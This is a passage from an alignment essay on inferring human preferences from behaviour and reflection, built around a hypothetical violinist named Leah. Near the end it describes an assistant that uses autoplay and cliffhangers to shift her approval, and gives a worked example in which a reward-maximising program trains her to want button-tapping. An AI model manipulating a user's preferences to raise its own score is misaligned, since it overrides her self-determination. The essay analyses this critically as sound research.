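All of this evidence is open to doubt. Leah answers in the morning, when she isn't tired, and the number five may come from her mother, who thought screens were for lazy people. Her ratings may also mislead, because if she tends to play when she is already cheerful, the music may not be what makes her mornings better. Mood is also only a rough sign of the growth Rogers cared about, since an hour on a difficult piece may help her grow and still leave her grumpy. Rogers would have expected her to keep revising her view, so he would not have settled on zero after a single month.

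More data would help with some of this. The assistant could suggest music on randomly chosen evenings and find out whether it improves her mood. But no amount of data about moods will settle whether mood, judgment or choice should count most.

### Wants and mistakes

The problem is worse than it looks, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program works backwards from someone's behaviour to the goals behind it. They describe a person with two components. The reward function, *R*, gives every action in every situation a score from −1 to 1, according to how much the person wants it. The planner, *p*, is everything that turns those wants into actions, including skill, laziness and bias. Together they produce the policy, π, which is a complete list of what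 the person would do in each situation:

p(R) = π

To make the task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the program already has π exactly, so it can predict everything the person will do. It still can't determine *R*, because for any reward function, some planner produces the same behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward function and outputs π.

Suppose Leah watches videos whenever she gets home after seven and plays the violin whenever she gets home earlier. Here are two rival accounts of her late nights:

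- She scores videos at 1 and music at 0, and her planner picks the action with the highest score. She watches videos because she wants to.
- She scores videos at −1 and music at 0, and her planner picks the action with the lowest score. She watches videos because she always does what she wants least.

Both accounts fit everything she does because the scores for her early nights are similar. On a third account, she scores everything at 0 and acts from pure habit, so an assistant has nothing to serve.

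Nobody would believe that Leah always does what she wants least, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor can't rule this out. Occam's razor is the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation, and scientists usually use it to dismiss strange theories that fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Once a program contains Leah's policy, it takes very little extra code to say "score whatever she does at 1 and everything else at 0" and "pick the highest score". The perverse account needs only a couple more minus signs, so both accounts are about as short as any account of her behaviour can be. Reversing both the wants and the planner in the correct account, whatever it is, also produces an account of nearly the same length on which she wants the exact opposite.

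They also argue that the account most people would accept is longer than these strange ones. An account in which Leah prefers music but takes the easy option when she is tired has to specify how tired she must be, how easy the option must be and how much she loses by taking it. Human biases are full of such detail, and an account that separates people's wants from their mistakes has to get it right. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

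But Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last claim only as a conjecture, and there is some reason to doubt it. Leah's brain presumably contains something like wants and something like shortcuts for pursuing them, so the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour may contain them as well. Accounts of nearly the same length can also differ greatly in probability. If each extra bit of code halves an account's probability, one that is ten bits longer is about a thousand times less likely.

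It would still be unwise to rely on this, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and a different language could reverse a ten-bit lead. The learner would also have to recognise which part of the code was a want. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want to win his money and think that she has the better hand, or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and think that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same move. Someone who could read Alice's thoughts like computer code might be able to tell which goal she had, but only if they knew what each part of the code meant, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

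A learner therefore needs at least one assumption about which acts are mistakes, and it can't get this assumption from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a normative assumption and compare the problem to Hume's point that claims about what is don't by themselves imply any claim about what ought to be. One example is "if someone regrets the same choice every morning, the choice was a mistake". The data don't establish this, because Leah's saying "five" every morning is also behaviour, and one could explain it as politeness towards an assistant that keeps asking.

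People constantly make normative assumptions about one another and often agree on them, which is why the perverse account of Leah seems absurd. An AI system that borrowed these shared assumptions could reject absurd accounts, but it would do less well with real conflicts. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgments of rationality vary between cultures, between people in the same culture, and even in one person who has just heard a new argument. The system would also adopt the political views of whoever supplied its assumptions. Liberals would tend to teach it that the evangelical Mark's religious scruples were the mistake, and conservatives that his attraction to men was.

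### Reasons and experiments

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from their behaviour, confuses reward with value. In human psychology, the paper argues, reward is a basic evaluation of an experience as good or bad, while the value of an outcome is everything it is worth to the person. A system that learns only an outcome's total value can't determine why someone values it. Leah may play the violin because she loves the sound, or because she and her sister play duets. If her sister moves abroad, an assistant that has stored only a high score for music can't determine whether to keep suggesting it.

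People are also still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) analyses this case mathematically. It considers a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall from the best strategy shrinks towards zero over time, and finds that watching her choices generally isn't enough to recover her full preferences. She may settle on the best option without ever showing how she ranks the others. If Leah ends up playing the violin every night, her choices won't show whether she would rather paint or watch videos when she can't play.

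The paper does obtain general guarantees if the person is Boltzmann-rational, though their accuracy depends on how often she encounters each situation. But it notes that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know exactly what each option is worth to her, and people don't. The guarantees are therefore least useful for people like Rogers's medical student, who was mistaken about what medicine was worth to him.

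### What Leah would want if she knew more

One possible normative assumption is that people's mistakes are whatever they would correct under better conditions. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a version of this for an AI system much more powerful than humans. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his "volition" is for box B, much as the man about to drink petrol really wanted gin.

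Yudkowsky measures a volition's distance from the actual person by how hard the volition would be to explain to them. Fred would accept the correction about the boxes at once, so the distance is short. The distance is medium if he would need a long education before the conclusion became obvious, and long if his present self would find it incomprehensible.

Under the full proposal, the system should work out what humankind as a whole would want if people knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were", and had "grown up farther together". It should then act where those wishes agree. The first two conditions appeal to knowledge and reasoning, as does Railton's idea of a fully informed adviser. The third appeals to what Frankfurt called higher-order desires, and so does a further rule that the system should count only the desires a person would want it to count.

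Yudkowsky illustrates the appeal to higher-order desires with another story about Fred, who decides to kill a man called Steve. Fred says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but he made that up, and his real reason is that he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated less, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition.

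This is the right answer, but Yudkowsky gets it because Fred's ideals are better than his impulses. Huckleberry Finn's ideals were worse than his impulses, since he thought that a better boy would have turned Jim in. If a system began by making Huck more like the boy he thought he should be, it would weaken his sympathy for Jim, and learning more about slavery afterwards might make little difference to him. If he learned about slavery first, he might stop wishing to be that boy. The same two changes could therefore have opposite results depending on their order.

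The outcome of reflection can depend on the path it takes, even if nobody makes a mistake. *On the limits of idealized values* imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist discovers that it would convert him too. He may regard the book as brainwashing before he reads it, but afterwards he would regard it as a more compelling vision of life. To know his idealised preferences, he must first decide whether his idealised self has read the book. The essay finds no neutral way to decide this, because the theory it examines defines a person's values as whatever the right process of reflection would produce, so there is no separate truth about his values that could show which process is right.

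Yudkowsky didn't mind if different starting points led to several stable results, as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. He also wanted the system to be much readier to prevent things than to bring them about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thought this might not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, though it was probably a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If people's extrapolated wishes turned out too chaotic, the system should ask a programmer or shut down safely instead of guessing.

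These precautions answer the objection when almost every way Leah might reflect leads to the same conclusion. With better information, she would presumably want to keep her eyesight and her friends however she reflected. But her conclusions are most likely to differ where her wants already conflict. She might decide to become a serious musician, or she might decide that she had been too hard on herself and that evenings are for resting. A cautious system would have to stop and let her choose the number of video nights.

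Yudkowsky similarly thinks that people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes further than the friend would readily agree to. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision stands. Yudkowsky makes an exception for a being like a genie, which could kill the friend by granting a foolish wish. An assistant that can do little more than hide some videos is closer to a human helper than to a genie.

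### Asking her to reflect

An assistant could help Leah reflect and then ask her what she thinks, instead of calculating what she would think after reflection. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that does this. They were responding to a common training method that combines many people's feedback into a single model of what is good, which can drown out minority views. They also thought that people construct their preferences in unfamiliar situations rather than simply looking them up.

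In the first study, 21 people judged whether a computer-controlled character was behaving respectfully as it moved around a small grid of orchards owned by different characters and earned rewards for picking apples. Each participant commented on a varied set of examples. A language model then guessed which features the participant was relying on and suggested others, and the participant explained which of these mattered. Next, the system asked about the example it was least sure of. Finally, the language model used the whole conversation to predict the participant's verdicts on new examples. A second study used the same procedure with nine people, who judged dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another.

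Each participant also labelled 50 scenarios so the researchers could check the predictions. Across the two studies, the system was 9–12% more accurate than a similar one that collected comments and explanations without the reflective dialogue.

The samples were small, and the system ran on GPT-3.5, a language model that is now outdated. A more serious problem is that participants labelled the scenarios after the dialogue. The system may have predicted their labels better because the dialogue brought out standards they already had, or because it gave them new ones to apply. Blair and colleagues might not see this as a fault, since they think people form such preferences through reflection. But people easily mistake suggested goals for their own, so accurate predictions don't show whose standards the system learned.

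The dialogue also draws out only what people judge on reflection. Leah could explain clearly why five nights of videos would be right, and the system might learn her reasons perfectly without learning anything about what she wants at nine in the evening. The system would do better to show her all the evidence and ask what she makes of it. If she saw that she had watched on 20 nights and felt better after music, she might admit that five was her mother's number and settle on twelve. Rogers's student learned similarly from chemistry results that didn't fit his picture of himself. But an assistant that chooses which evidence to show her first can influence where she settles.

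### Approval that the system helped to produce

If any assistant will influence Leah, we can ask whether its influence is good. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose that developers should consider how an AI system changes people's preferences over time, not only whether it satisfies their current ones. They think preferences come in layers, from passing urges through practical goals and identities to abstract values. Leah may want to relax tonight, learn a piece by June, be a musician and live a creative life, all at once. Kanwal and Tran want changes in these layers to be coherent, rest on good evidence, stay within limits on manipulation, leave the person more able to act, and be ones the person endorses on reflection.

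The endorsement condition is attractive because it lets Leah be the judge. But it fails when used alone, for the same reason that Alypius's later love of the games didn't justify his friends in dragging him there. Suppose her assistant starts a video every night for a year, chooses series that end on cliffhangers and never mentions the violin. In January, she says five nights of videos would be right. By June she says 15, and by December she says every night is fine and she used to be silly about it. Her judgment now agrees with her choices, and she approves of how the year went.

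Leah might come to approve of the other policies too. After a year of hidden videos, she might be proud of her discipline. After a year of nightly music, she might belong to a quartet and think her earlier evenings were wasted. Kanwal and Tran cite research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. If so, people with conflicting wants may be especially easy to win over. Leah's later regret could count against a policy, but we can't use her later approval to choose among three policies that would each leave her satisfied.

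The same influence may have affected the evidence from the start. Ruan (2026) notes in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to induce. If Leah watched videos on 20 nights partly because each one started automatically after the last, the count is evidence about the software as well as about her.

A program could learn to change people's wants even if nobody designed it to. Armstrong and Mindermann explain how, and an example with invented numbers illustrates their reasoning. Suppose a program scores each month by how far Leah gets what she wants. It gives a probability of 98% to the theory that she wants music, and 2% to the theory that her real wants include whatever the program trains her to want. Leaving her alone scores 60 on both theories. Training her to love tapping a button scores 58 on the likely theory, because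 she loses a little time for music, and 300 on the unlikely one, because tapping a button is so easy. The expected score for training her is (0.98 × 58) + (0.02 × 300) = 62.84, which is more than 60, so the program trains her.

Even without the unlikely theory, the program can gain if Leah is imperfectly rational, because it could take control and make her pursue music perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann say a person's reward function is overridden when she is put in a situation where her actions serve it badly. Training Leah to tap a button could count as overriding her by this definition, but we can apply the definition only after deciding what she originally wanted. They also admit that their mathematics doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

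Letting a person's earlier self decide can seem right. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes Bob, who has a very low opinion of conspiracy theorists. He would plausibly have a strong preference that a system not show him conspiracy theories, and an even stronger one for a future in which he had become a conspiracy theorist himself. That future Bob would presumably disagree, but most people will side with the present Bob.

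They would be less willing to side with the earlier self in other cases. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and points out that most Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, partly because it had abolished slavery and accepted interracial marriage. Rogers's student would probably have refused counselling if someone had told him beforehand that it would end his wish to be a doctor, but he was glad of it afterwards. His later approval looks trustworthy, unlike the later Bob's, even though a relationship with someone else helped to change the student too.

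The difference must lie in how the change came about. *On the limits of idealized values* considers testing whether the method of persuasion would have worked with any content. An orator who could convince people of anything is a poor guide to what they should value. Cliffhangers fail this test, since they would keep Leah watching almost any series. The counsellor passes it more easily, because he hadn't pressed the student towards a particular career and much of the persuasion came from the student's own dislike of chemistry. But the test is imperfect. Children become attached to whichever family and town they grow up in, and few people think that makes the attachment suspect. The novel that creates egoists, however, might work only because of what it says, and so pass the test.

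An assistant could also stop influencing a person and see whether her answer changes. If Leah says in December that a video every night is fine, it could turn off automatic play, put the violin back among its suggestions and ask again in March. If she still says the same, her approval depends less on the assistant than it seemed to, though this isn't conclusive because a habit can outlast whatever started it. If her answer falls back to five, the assistant should stop treating her approval in December as permission. However, a company that earns money from each video has little reason to run this test, since it would have to turn off automatic play for three months.
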